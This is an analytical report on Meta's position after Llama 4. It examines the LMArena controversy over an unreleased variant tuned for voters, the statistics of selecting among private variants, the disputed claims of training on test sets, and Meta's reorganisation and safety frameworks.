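# Meta after Llama 4: the benchmark controversy, the superintelligence reorganization and the effect on its AI safety framework

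## How far behind was Meta, and what would count as catch-up behavior?

Meta Platforms, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, also builds large general-purpose AI models. It released them under the name Llama from February 2023 to April 2025. For the last of that line, Llama 4, Meta advertised a leaderboard score that came from a version it did not release, and many users found the released models weak. Within three months, Meta had bought 49% of Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers. It had also put Scale's cofounder Alexandr Wang in charge of a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL), and begun offering researchers at rival companies very large sums to join. MSL released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026. In the same month, Meta replaced its policy on catastrophic risks from its models.

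People who worry about competition between AI companies often argue that a developer that falls behind will take more risks to catch up. Meta is a good test of this argument because it fell behind publicly and has published both versions of its safety framework.

A *frontier model* is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, instead ranks models by users' votes between two anonymous answers. A model's *weights* are the numbers that training produces. A developer that releases *open weights* lets anyone download, run and modify the model, and cannot take the release back.

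### Llama and its last generation

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, presented Llama 4 as a major step toward making open-source AI the global standard, according to Digital Watch's *Llama 4 Maverick and Scout challenge top AI benchmarks*. TBPN Digest (2025), a summary of a technology talk show, gives a more commercial explanation, which is that if good models are free, no other company can use its control of AI to squeeze Meta's advertising business. This is the commentators' interpretation, not something Meta said, but it fits the license, which barred commercial use by companies with 700 million or more monthly users and so kept Meta's largest competitors from using the models freely.

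Meta released two Llama 4 models on the weekend of April 5, 2025, and previewed a third. All three use a "mixture of experts" design, in which only part of the network runs for any given piece of text. This makes a large model cheaper to use. *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts* lists the sizes:

- Scout has 109 billion parameters, of which 17 billion are active at a time. Meta advertised that it could take in 10 million tokens (word fragments) at once.
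- Maverick has 400 billion parameters, also with 17 billion active. This is the model at the center of the leaderboard dispute.
- Behemoth was to have nearly 2 trillion, with 288 billion active. Meta used its outputs to help train Maverick.

The Letter Two's *Meta Launches Llama 4 Scout and Maverick* (2025) mentions a report that Meta had delayed Llama 4's launch several times because the model missed the company's own technical targets.

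Meta never released Behemoth. In a launch post that the blogger Willison reproduced, Ahmad Al-Dahle, then Meta's head of generative AI, said the model was "still training" and beat GPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Pro on several science and mathematics benchmarks. Even in Meta's own tests, though, it trailed OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. A year later, *Muse Spark* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) described the model of that name as Meta's first new release since April 2025. By then Meta had little reason to finish Behemoth. *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* (Kahn, 2026) reports Meta's claim that it had rebuilt its methods from the ground up and could now match Maverick with less than a tenth of the computing power. It is less clear when Meta gave up on Behemoth.

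### Timeline

- **February 2025:** Meta publishes its Frontier AI Framework (the "2025 framework"), a policy on catastrophic risks from its models.
- **April 5, 2025:** Meta launches Llama 4.
- **April 12, 2025:** The released version of Maverick stands 32nd on LMArena, where Meta's unreleased variant had ranked second.
- **June 2025:** Meta pays $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI and hires Wang as chief AI officer.
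- **Mid-2025:** Meta forms MSL under Wang and starts rebuilding its AI work.
- **March 2026:** Meta sets up a separate applied AI engineering organization under Maher Saba, outside Wang's division.
- **April 2026:** Meta replaces the 2025 framework with its Advanced AI Scaling Framework (the "2026 framework").
- **April 8, 2026:** Meta launches Muse Spark, without open weights.
- **July 9, 2026:** Meta releases Muse Spark 1.1. Versions 1.2 and 1.3 follow in August and September.
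- **October 12, 2026:** Meta releases Muse Wonder and the more capable Muse Wonder Full.

Muse Spark ended the strategy of releasing open models that had set Meta apart. At first the model ran only in Meta's own products and in a private preview for selected partners. Kahn points out that this made it more closed than the paid models of Meta's rivals. Meta said it hoped to open later versions. The change worried developers who had built on Llama, according to *Life After Llama*. By July Meta was selling access to Muse Spark 1.1 and competing largely on price.

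### Meta's distance from the leaders

The best single measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one scale so that models from different years can be compared. The scale has no maximum, and harder benchmarks are more informative about a model's general capability. The scores below use data from September 1, 2026. The last column, calculated from the same data, shows how long before Meta's release the first rival model with an equal or higher score came out.

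| Meta's model | Released | Score | Best model then available | Its score | Meta's lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-405B | July 2024 | 129.0 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130.0 | 1 month |
| Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | 133.0 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 144.6 | 7 months |
| Muse Spark | April 2026 | 152.6 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 158.6 | 5 months |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | July 2026 | 154.3 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 7 months |
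| Muse Spark 1.2 | August 2026 | 155.2 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 6 months |

In the summer of 2024, Meta was nearly level with the best closed models and was giving its own away. Nine months later it was almost 12 points behind. Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges are several points wide (128.5 to 135.0 for Maverick), so a difference of a month or two in the last column means little, but the gap in April 2025 is far too large to be noise.

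The main change in between was the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. OpenAI released the first in September 2024. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, followed in January 2025 with R1 (139.7), and Anthropic in February with Claude 3.7 Sonnet (141.8). In Artificial Analysis' *State of AI Q1 2025 Highlights Report* (2025), all the highest-scoring models are reasoning models, with OpenAI, Google and xAI in the lead. Meta had none until Muse Spark. Maverick was under 5 points behind the best non-reasoning model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 (137.6). The other 7 points of the gap came from reasoning, which Meta had not yet brought to market.

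The comparison with DeepSeek was probably more painful. DeepSeek also released open weights, and its V3 model of March 2025, which was not a reasoning model either, scored 137.1. Meta had therefore lost the lead even among companies that released open weights. Its models also did poorly on long documents. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports a test of story comprehension at 120,000 tokens in which Gemini 2.5 Pro got 90.6% right, Maverick 28.1% and Scout 15.6%. Still, on the day it came out, Maverick ranked 15th of the 101 models that Epoch AI tracked, according to Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick*.

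The table also suggests that Meta recovered less than its announcements implied. Muse Spark cut the gap in points by about half, but in August 2026 Meta was still six months behind the leaders, about as far as it had been with Llama 4. It had stopped falling further behind, which took a great deal of work while the frontier was rising by about 14 points a year.

Press reports more often quote a different measure, Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index. The company keeps replacing old tests with harder ones, so the similar release scores of Maverick (50) and Muse Spark (52) do not mean that Meta went a year without progress. On the version in use in April 2026, Maverick scored 18. (Artificial Analysis described that as the score "at the time of their release", but The Decoder's reports from April 2025 give 49 and then 50, so 18 must come from the later version.) Muse Spark's score then fell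 from 52 to 43 by July, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.1* (2026), though the model had not changed. Muse Spark 1.3 went from 62 at its September preview to 37 this autumn.

Only scores from the same version and date are comparable. Compared that way, Meta steadily narrowed the gap over the summer. Muse Spark 1.1 was 9 points behind the leader in July (51 against 60), and Muse Spark 1.2 was 7 behind in August (54 against 61), as OODA Loop's *Muse Spark 1.2* reports. In early September, Artificial Analysis (2026) put the limited preview of Muse Spark 1.3 4 points behind Claude Fable 5.1 (62 against 66). *Meta releases Muse Wonder AI models* (Riley, 2026) reports that Muse Wonder Full was 2 points behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 when it came out in October.

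Two weeks later, on October 27, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 5 of the index, with 60% of the weight on tests whose questions or answers are private. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58. Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places and a Google model came next at 50, which leaves Muse Wonder Full at 50 or lower. The gap had grown from 2 points to at least 8 with no new model involved. It could have grown because Meta had tuned its models to the public tests, or because harder tests spread out the scores across the field. The best open-weights model also went from 3 points behind to 12 in the same change, which is consistent with the second explanation. The index scores alone can't show which explanation is right.

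The most recent figures look worse for Meta. Muse Wonder scored 44 in Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026), while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, scored 65 in Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. This 21-point gap somewhat exaggerates how far Meta is behind, since Muse Wonder is the weaker of the two October models. The stronger, Muse Wonder Full, is at 50 or lower, which still leaves a gap of at least 15 points.

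### Three meanings of "catching up"

Catch-up behavior is whatever a developer does to close a gap with the leaders. Meta's critics have had at least three different things in mind: that it spent and hired on an enormous scale, that it overstated its results, and that it lowered its safety standards. The evidence for the first two is strong, but it doesn't establish the third.

Kahn reports pay packages that reached hundreds of millions of dollars and commitments of hundreds of billions for computing infrastructure. Spending of this kind can push safety practice in either direction. It creates pressure to show results soon, but it also pays for safety researchers and testing, and it gives a company a way to catch up without cutting corners. Competitive pressure could cause both lavish hiring and careless testing, but the scores above are already enough to establish that pressure. The open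 question is how Meta's safety decisions respond to it, and the size of the company's payroll is almost no evidence of that.

The leaderboard episode is more relevant because it concerns honesty. Meta promoted a score from a variant tuned to please human voters but released a different model to the public. That is good reason to trust Meta's own test results less, including its safety results. But a company that distrusted outsiders' judgment of its safety would want to distort results in the opposite direction. Meta gained on LMArena by making a model look more capable, while a developer in a hurry gains when its model looks less capable in a test of whether it can help someone build a biological weapon. A company willing to do one may be willing to do the other, but the evidence for that has to come from the safety tests themselves.

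Possible signs of catch-up behavior would include Meta raising the level of danger at which it holds a model back, dropping a test it used to run, giving its testers less time, or releasing a model with more *residual risk* (the risk that remains after safeguards) than it would once have accepted. Showing that any of these happened because of competition requires comparing Meta's earlier and later practice, and then finding some reason to attribute the change to competition rather than, say, a new law or a better understanding of the risks.

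The 2025 framework came out two months before Llama 4, so its weaknesses cannot be a reaction to that model's reception, though they could be a reaction to o1 and DeepSeek-R1, which were already out. Meta also stopped releasing weights as it recovered, and this change points away from greater risk. It let Meta keep the ability to monitor its models, update their safeguards and withdraw them, none of which it could do with a copy of Llama on someone else's computer. Meta may well have done this for purely commercial reasons, but the effect on misuse is the same.

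## How did Meta get its LMArena score, and how far did it overstate the released model?

Meta was testing 27 variants on LMArena in March 2025, and it may well have chosen the Maverick variant it advertised, which was tuned to please the site's voters, from among them. The rating of 1417 came from real votes, but nobody could download the model that received them.

Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, wrote that people were judging billions of dollars of investment by LMArena ratings. How badly Meta's rating misled anyone depends on what a rating means, which is less obvious than it seems.

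### From votes to ratings

LMArena calls each comparison of two anonymous answers a battle, and voters can also declare a tie. The simplest way to rank the models would be by the share of battles each one wins. But a model that happened to meet weak opponents would then look better than it is, as Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, explain. LMArena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that is also common in sports rankings. It gives each model a single number for its strength and assumes that the chance of one model beating another depends only on the difference between their numbers. If a model's rating is *d* points above its opponent's, its expected win rate is

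$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}$$

Two models with equal ratings each have a predicted 50% chance of winning a vote between them. A 10-point lead raises the higher-rated model's chance to 51.4%, a 100-point lead to 64%, and a 400-point lead to 91%. LMArena's software looks for the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. Only the differences between ratings matter, since adding 100 to every rating would not change the predictions. Chess players' Elo ratings use a similar curve, and LMArena used Elo at first, which is why Meta and the press wrote of an "ELO" of 1417.

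The method can compare two models that were never paired directly if a chain of other battles connects them. It assumes that the votes behind each rating are a fair sample of the model's performance. That assumption fails if a developer can collect several ratings in private and publish only the best.

Ranks make the differences between the top models look larger than they are. Willison's *25 posts tagged “chatbot-arena”* reproduces the leaderboard of April 17, 2025, when Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro led with 1439 and four models shared second place with ratings from 1407 down to 1392. A model with Meta's score of 1417 would be expected to win 51% of battles against the best of those four and 47% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. So even taken at face value, Meta's second place meant that Maverick was roughly level with several rivals.

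### What Meta disclosed, and when people noticed

The score appears near the top of Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), the launch announcement of April 5. Meta wrote that Maverick gave the best performance for its cost in its class, "with an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". Two bullet points later, it invited readers to download Maverick, without saying that the download was a different model from the rated version. The fine print was slightly more explicit and described the rated version as "optimized for conversationality". TechCrunch first reported this, according to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025).

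By then many users had noticed that Maverick behaved very differently on LMArena than on other services, even with Meta's recommended system prompt. In Interconnects' *Llama 4* (2025), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert called the advertised results "fake" and said that Meta had slighted its own community by not releasing the model behind its main marketing claim. "Fake" seems too strong to me, since people really cast those votes, but the second complaint is hard to rebut.

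Two days after the launch, LMArena said that Meta's reading of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers" (statement reposted by Willison, 2025). It said Meta should have made it clearer that the model it submitted was customized for human preference. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the variant's battles, with the prompts, answers and votes, and promised to add the released version to the leaderboard and change its rules.

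Meta had not broken an explicit rule against customized models, as both The Verge and heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* point out. It had also labeled the model honestly, as "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental". LMArena is partly to blame. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, published a few weeks later, LMArena says it had always published results only for publicly available models. Yet it had listed the experimental Maverick in second place, although the model was not publicly available and its name showed that it was experimental.

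Meta spokesperson Ashley Gabriel told The Verge that the company experiments with "all types of custom variants" and that this one, tuned for chat, "also performs well on LMArena". Meta separately denied a rumor that it had trained Llama 4 on test questions. About three weeks later, Zuckerberg was franker in a podcast interview that Willison quotes. He said it had been "relatively easy" to tune a version of Maverick that could be "way at the top", and that the released model ranked lower because it lacked that tuning. He added that many benchmarks are easy to game and that Meta would rather go by what users of its products value.

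That is a reasonable view of benchmarks, but an awkward one for Meta, which had cited this benchmark in the opening lines of its announcement. Meta's chief executive also confirmed that the high rating came from tuning, and that the downloadable model had none of that tuning.

### The gap between the two versions

The released Maverick ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it, The Decoder reported on April 12. That put it behind older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to Digital Watch's *Benchmark backlash hits Meta’s Maverick model*.

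The released Maverick ranked 32nd, and the fifth-place model had 1392 points on April 17, so the released version must have been at least 25 points below the advertised 1417. With a 25-point gap, voters would have preferred the advertised version in 54% of battles. The real gap was almost certainly much larger, because more than two dozen models ranked between fifth and 32nd place. A gap of 100 to 150 points seems a fair estimate, and it implies that voters would have preferred the advertised version in 64% to 70% of battles.

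The gap between second and 32nd place on LMArena measures how far Meta overstated the model's appeal to voters, not its ability. The Decoder points out that the same leaderboard placed the older Qwen 2.5 above Anthropic's widely used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and that the differences between models were often marginal. The released Maverick ranked 15th on Epoch AI's combined benchmarks on the day it came out, so 32nd place probably understated its ability a little, though second place overstated it.

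The published battles give a good idea of what voters liked. The experimental version wrote longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder. One reader quoted on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog had trouble finding an answer that did not begin by praising the user's question. Beebom's *Meta Under Fire for Manipulating Llama 4 Benchmark* reviewed the battles and found it baffling that voters kept choosing answers that were wordy and often wrong. Lambert found the experimental version's character "juvenile" and thought the released model was quite smart, with a reasonable tone. If Lambert is right, the tuning made the model worse for at least some of the people Meta hoped to impress.

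LMArena has a partial correction for this, called style control, which takes the length and formatting of answers into account when it fits the ratings. With style control on, the experimental Maverick fell from second place to fifth, with a rating of 1307. (The drop from 1417 to 1307 does not measure the effect of style, because the two ratings come from separate fits.) Fifth is still far above 32nd, so length and formatting explain only part of the variant's success. The ranks can't show how much of the rest came from things the correction would miss, such as flattery and a chatty tone, and how much came from better answers.

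### Twenty-seven variants in a month

At the end of April 2025, Singh and colleagues published evidence that the experimental Maverick was not an isolated case. Most of them worked at Cohere, which competes with Meta and had its own models on LMArena, an interest they disclose. The rest worked at universities and the Allen Institute for AI. They had begun asking questions in November 2024, when one of Cohere's models seemed to be getting fewer battles than rivals' models, and learned that some developers were testing several private variants at once.

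Their data cover 2 million battles and 243 models from 42 developers, between January 2024 and April 2025. The count of private variants rests on a much smaller set of about 5,800 battles, which the researchers scraped from the site between January and March 2025, recording what the anonymous models replied about their own identity. Models can get this wrong, so the count is not exact. But the differences between developers are large:

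- Meta had 27 private variants on the main leaderboard, all in March, just before the Llama 4 launch. Another 16 on the separate leaderboard for images brought its total to 43.
- Google had 10, nearly all of them versions of its closed Gemini models.
- Reka, a small startup, had one.
- Academic laboratories had none.

LMArena disputed a good deal of the paper, but its reply does not contest the figure of 27.

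Meta probably chose the advertised version because it scored best among the 27 variants, but Singh and colleagues could not confirm this because they could not see the variants' ratings. Instead, they studied the effect of such a choice in two ways.

The first was a simulation that created imaginary variants with an average strength of 1200, generated battles for them, fitted the ratings and recorded the highest. With 20 variants, the highest rating was about 50 points above what a single entry would get. (A summary box in the paper gives about 100 points from only 10 variants, which looks like a leftover from an earlier version.) In a related simulation, a developer with weaker models overtook one with stronger models because it could try many variants while its rival could enter only one.

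The second was an experiment on LMArena itself. In March 2025 the researchers entered two identical copies of Cohere's small image model, Aya Vision 8B, without telling LMArena they were the same. One copy scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models between them. They also entered two different versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B, both serious candidates for release. Those scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

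Private testing also gives a developer data, because a developer that serves its own model sees every prompt users send to it. The Cohere researchers' share of Arena prompts rose from 5.9% with one variant to 19.4% with three. Those prompts are useful because some recur, and 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 came back word for word in January. When the researchers trained a model on a mix with 70% Arena data rather than none, its win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed test built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it gained little on other tasks. LMArena objects that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses an AI model as the judge, so the result does not directly measure human votes. That objection is fair, though the researchers cite a 98.6% correlation between the two rankings. The experiment does not address whether Meta used Arena prompts to tune Maverick.

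### How much was luck?

A developer that picks the best of many ratings benefits both from real differences in how much the variants appeal to voters and from lucky runs of votes.

Even if all 27 of Meta's variants were equally good, their ratings would differ, because each would rest on a limited number of votes. If the errors in these ratings are normally distributed, the highest of the 27 will on average be about two standard deviations above the true level. This advantage grows slowly with the number of variants, from 0.56 standard deviations for the better of two to 1.5 for the best of 10 and 2.25 for the best of 50.

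The standard deviation of a model's rating is inversely proportional to the square root of its number of votes, so it can be estimated for any vote total from one example. On the April 17 leaderboard, Gemini 2.5 Flash had 3,325 votes and a 95% confidence interval of about 11 or 12 points either side of its rating, which makes one standard deviation about 6 points.

| Votes for each variant | One standard deviation | Expected luck of the best of 27 | Its expected win rate against an equal model |
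|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 11 points | 21 points | 53% |
| 2,000 | 8 points | 15 points | 52% |
| 3,000 | 6 points | 12 points | 52% |

Luck could therefore have added roughly 10 to 20 points to Meta's rating. That is enough to move a model several places near the top, where ratings are close together, but it can't explain a fall from second to 32nd if the gap was anywhere near 100 points. Most of a gap that size must have come from tuning, which is also what Zuckerberg described.

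Suppose instead that the variants differ in their real appeal to voters, with a standard deviation of 15 points, and that their scores also contain noise with a standard deviation of 6 points. The best of 27 would then score about 32 points above the average variant. Roughly 28 of those points would reflect real appeal and 4 or 5 would be luck. More votes would remove the luck but not the 28 points, because voters do prefer that variant.

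This explains much of the disagreement between the researchers and LMArena. In a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, LMArena objected that an earlier version of the simulation drew numbers from a bell curve whose width the researchers had chosen, and that the result depended entirely on that width. LMArena ran its own simulation with identical variants, starting from real Arena data, and found a gain of only about 11 points from 50 variants with 3,000 votes each. The method in the table gives a similar gain of 14. To get the researchers' 50 points from 20 variants, the ratings would need a standard deviation of about 27 points, more than four times the noise in the ratings of LMArena's models after 3,000 votes. The researchers' simulation therefore makes sense only if voters actually like some variants much more than others.

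The researchers replied that it is unrealistic to assume identical variants, because versions of a model often vary in capability, The Decoder reports. I think each side is right about the question it is answering.

As LMArena argues, luck adds little to a model's rating once it has a few thousand votes, but the researchers are right that a developer with 27 tries will end up with a higher rating than a developer with one try.

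The Aya experiment fits this reading. LMArena correctly pointed out that the 17-point difference between the two identical copies was ordinary noise, since their confidence intervals overlap. But a developer benefits from noise when it can discard the lower score. The 38-point gap between the two versions of the larger model more strongly suggests a real difference, although the researchers chose to show the highest and lowest scores they obtained, which makes the gap look more typical than it probably was.

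### LMArena's defense and its current rules

More broadly, LMArena argued that private testing is good for everyone, because developers always try many versions before a release and a benchmark should help them find the best one. It denied favoring large companies, saying that any developer could enter as many variants as LMArena had room for. It said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, counting image models, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. It also denied that the policy was secret, because its rules on unreleased models had been public since March 2024.

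The last point is weaker than it sounds, because LMArena promised in the same reply that a future version of the rules would "explicitly state" that every developer could test several variants. A small laboratory reading the old rules could easily have missed that option.

The defense of private testing also doesn't cover what Meta did. If a developer tests 27 versions and releases the one voters like best, the rating fairly reflects that model's popularity, though luck may affect it somewhat. Meta advertised the rating of the voters' favorite but released a different model. Even a complete ban on private testing would not have prevented this, because Meta could have tuned a single variant for voters and entered only that.

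LMArena has since shortened its name to Arena, and its rules now deal with the two problems separately. They have become strict about substituting one model for another. A developer that wants a public rating before release must confirm in writing that the rated model is identical to the one it will release, and must release it within two weeks of the score. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the public version. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), dated April 30, and its newer *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* both include these terms. Meta could not have kept its experimental Maverick in second place under these rules.

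LMArena still lets developers test several anonymous variants, receive the results privately and withdraw a model before testing ends. Singh and colleagues had asked it to publish every score, including those of private variants, and to cap the number of variants, for example at three at a time. LMArena did neither. It now labels a model's score as preliminary if the developer tested the model anonymously before release, and removes the label once enough new votes have come in. The new votes correct for luck, for the reason given above, but not for tuning to voters' taste.

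Arena did meet some of the other demands. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, as revised in mid-2025, committed it to publishing a list of retired models from June 15 and all the votes behind the public leaderboard from July 1, so that outsiders could recompute the ratings. The newest rules mention releasing only a fraction of the data.

A developer can therefore still tune a model for voters, provided that it releases that model. On the November 22, 2026 leaderboard (Arena, 2026), the released Llama 4 Maverick ranks 260th of 427 models, a few places below Meta's own Llama 3.1-405B from July 2024. Meta's Muse Wonder is fourth with 1,512 points, 15 behind the leader and 10 ahead of Claude Fable 5.2, although Fable 5.2 leads it by 21 points on Artificial Analysis' index of harder tasks. Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4.6 is also a point above Fable 5.2 on Arena, so scores there seem to depend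 on qualities that have little to do with how hard a problem a model can solve. Muse Wonder's lead over Fable 5.2 is not evidence that Meta has tuned it for Arena.

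## What was later admitted about the Llama 4 results, and who lost authority?

By the end of April 2025, Zuckerberg had conceded that Meta tuned one version of Maverick for one leaderboard. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, admitted more in a January 2026 interview with the Financial Times. "Results were fudged a little bit," he said, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* quotes him as saying the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results". LeCun also said that Zuckerberg was very upset, lost confidence in everyone involved and sidelined the entire generative AI organization.

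Slashdot's editors presented the interview in their headline as confirmation that Meta manipulated its benchmarks. LeCun was in a better position to know about the fallout than about the tests.

### What LeCun could have known

LeCun joined Facebook in 2013 as the founding director of its research laboratory, Fundamental AI Research (FAIR), according to Smith's *The rise of Yann LeCun* (2025). FAIR built the first Llama, released in early 2023. A different team developed all later versions, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried in Dow Jones' *Meta Is Delaying the Rollout of Its Flagship AI Model* (2025). That team belonged to the generative AI group (GenAI), which Ahmad Al-Dahle founded in early 2023, after the launch of ChatGPT. LeCun has said that he had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models after the first Llama.

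LeCun probably took no part in testing Llama 4 and learned what happened from colleagues. Until mid-2025 he reported to Chris Cox, the chief product officer, who reorganized the Llama team that May. So he could easily have heard what Meta's executives concluded about the tests, and he could see for himself who lost influence afterward.

LeCun had reasons to be harsh. He considers large language models a dead end on the way to superintelligence, and his new company, Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, is building an alternative that learns from video and spatial data. That alternative looks more promising if Llama 4 looks bad. He also complained that Meta's product teams had passed over FAIR's new ideas for ones that were safe and proven.

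But LeCun's sharpest criticism was of Wang and the new recruits, who arrived after Llama 4 came out and had no stake in its test results. Someone who wanted to damage the company would probably also have used a stronger phrase than "a little bit". His statement is good evidence that senior people at Meta believed the team had picked models to suit the tests, but much weaker evidence of how many tests this affected.

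### Three separate charges

Critics have accused Meta of promoting a poorly disclosed variant on LMArena, of using a different variant for each benchmark, and of training on test questions. Meta could have done any one of these without the others.

Zuckerberg confirmed the tuning behind the LMArena charge, so the charge doesn't depend on LeCun. He volunteered this when the podcast host, Patel, had asked only why the released Maverick ranked 35th and seemed to trail o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The remaining dispute is whether Meta's launch post disclosed enough.

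LeCun's statement is the main evidence for the charge that Meta chose a variant for each benchmark, but it can be read in two ways. He may have meant only that Meta used one model for LMArena and another for everything else, which fits his words and was public knowledge within days of the launch. The Decoder seems to read him this way, since it remarks that the practice came out almost immediately. Or he may have meant that Meta used several variants across the ordinary tests of mathematics, coding and knowledge, and published the best score on each. Briefly's *Yann LeCun*, a news aggregator's summary, is closer to this second reading because it describes different versions of both Maverick and Scout on different benchmarks, though this may be a journalist's paraphrase.

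The broader practice would be more serious, because no single model would have achieved all the published scores. Suppose a developer tests 27 variants on ten benchmarks, scores on each benchmark have a standard deviation of one percentage point, and a variant's score on one benchmark doesn't predict its score on another. The best single variant would beat the average variant by about 0.6 points per benchmark. Choosing the best variant separately for each benchmark would increase that gain to about 2 points. That could put a model ahead of a close rival in a launch announcement, but it wouldn't raise Maverick's scores to the level of a reasoning model's. Deliberate tuning for each test could add more, as it did on LMArena.

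Dow Jones reported in May 2025 that Meta engineers and researchers worried Behemoth would not perform as well as the company's public statements suggested. But the report attributed their worry to training difficulties, so it doesn't show that anyone had picked model variants to produce Meta's published results.

The charge that Meta trained Llama 4 on test questions has the least support. A *test set* is the set of questions that a benchmark uses to evaluate a finished model, as ITPro's *Meta executive denies hyping up Llama 4 benchmark scores* explains. A model trained on those questions and their answers can score well without having the ability the benchmark is meant to measure.

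The accusation came from an anonymous post on 1point3acres, a Chinese-language forum, which someone then copied to Reddit. The writer claimed to work in GenAI and said the model had done poorly in internal tests. According to the post, as quoted by VentureBeat, leaders then "suggested blending test sets from various benchmarks during the post-training process", the later stage of training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant. The writer also claimed to have resigned and asked Meta to leave their name off the technical report, according to Neowin's *Meta pushes back on Llama 4 benchmark cheating allegations*.

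Nobody has verified the post, and Reddit users doubted it at the time. It mentions a deadline at the end of April, which fits the Journal's later report that Meta had planned to release Behemoth at its developer conference that month. But the date of the conference was public, so an outsider could have guessed the deadline. The post also repeats a rumor that Meta's "VP of AI" had resigned for the same reason, which is probably a garbled reference to Joelle Pineau, who had announced her departure before the launch. Even if the writer was a real employee, he or she accuses Meta's leaders only of suggesting the practice in the passage quoted, which doesn't establish that the released models had trained on any test set.

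Al-Dahle publicly denied the charge, saying "that's simply not true and we would never do that". He had an interest in denying it, but he was also in a position to know. Nothing published since contradicts him, including LeCun's account, because picking the most suitable model for a test is different from training a model on the test. But the denial is narrow, since Al-Dahle's statement, which VentureBeat prints in full, does not mention LMArena or the use of different variants.

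### Al-Dahle's explanation and the outside tests

Al-Dahle's other explanation for the poor results was that Meta had released the models as soon as they were ready, and that it would take several days for "all the public implementations to get dialed in". This is plausible, because companies that host an open-weights model run it with their own software, and bugs in that software can make its answers worse. Such bugs could explain why Maverick did better on one service than on another, but not why the LMArena version behaved differently from all of them, since that was a different model. Zuckerberg also didn't blame bugs for the released model's low rank three weeks later, in the remarks that Willison quotes.

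Outside tests could in principle help distinguish between the charges. If Meta chose a different variant for each benchmark, the released Maverick should fall short of Meta's figures when outsiders repeat its tests. If Meta trained the released model on test questions, outsiders should be able to reproduce its scores on those questions, but the model should do worse on new ones. Faulty software would also produce a shortfall, but it would disappear as the hosts fixed their mistakes.

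Many outside testers got results that did not match Meta's, according to Briefly. This makes it more likely that Meta used several variants or that the software was faulty than that Meta trained on test questions, but it is impossible to say which without the individual scores and dates. In the best-known early test, a user ran Maverick on aider polyglot, a set of 225 coding tasks, and it scored 16%. VentureBeat notes that this was well below the older DeepSeek V3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The score is bad for a model of Maverick's size, but it shows only that the model was weak at these tasks or that its software was faulty. To show that Meta used another variant for its own figures, someone would have to repeat Meta's tests under the same conditions.

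Other complaints concerned Meta's advertising. The AI author Andriy Burkov argued that Scout's 10-million-token capacity was "virtual", because Meta had not trained any model on prompts longer than 256,000 tokens. He said the model would accept longer texts but usually give low-quality answers. Scout's poor result at 120,000 tokens suggests that even 256,000 was optimistic.

Neither The Decoder nor *AI godfather Yann LeCun calls Meta billionaire AI chief Alexandr Wang 'inexperienced'* (Ngo, 2026) reports a reply from Meta to LeCun's statements. Meta's silence proves little, since companies often ignore criticism from departing employees. But it means Meta has never publicly said which variants produced which Llama 4 scores, information that would settle the question.

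### How the generative AI group lost control

LeCun's account of the fallout has much better support. *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026) summarizes an October 2026 podcast in which Zuckerberg and Wang described how the fallout began. In April 2025, shortly after the launch, Zuckerberg began asking for advice and called Wang, who was still running Scale AI, and they talked for about 44 minutes. Two days later Wang sent a long memo saying that in Zuckerberg's place he would rely on a small number of very good people and be willing to start from scratch. Zuckerberg said that Meta was "not happy with the trajectory that we were on with Llama 4" and that he had been prepared to rebuild the team.

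Zuckerberg has confirmed that he lost faith in the Llama 4 effort within weeks, but his reason differs from LeCun's. LeCun links the loss of confidence to the benchmark affair, while Zuckerberg talked about the direction of the models. The Journal's report supports Zuckerberg's explanation. It said senior executives were frustrated with the Llama 4 team's performance, blamed the team for the lack of progress on Behemoth and were considering significant management changes. Nusca (2025), in *Why Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout*, concluded from this that "heads could roll".

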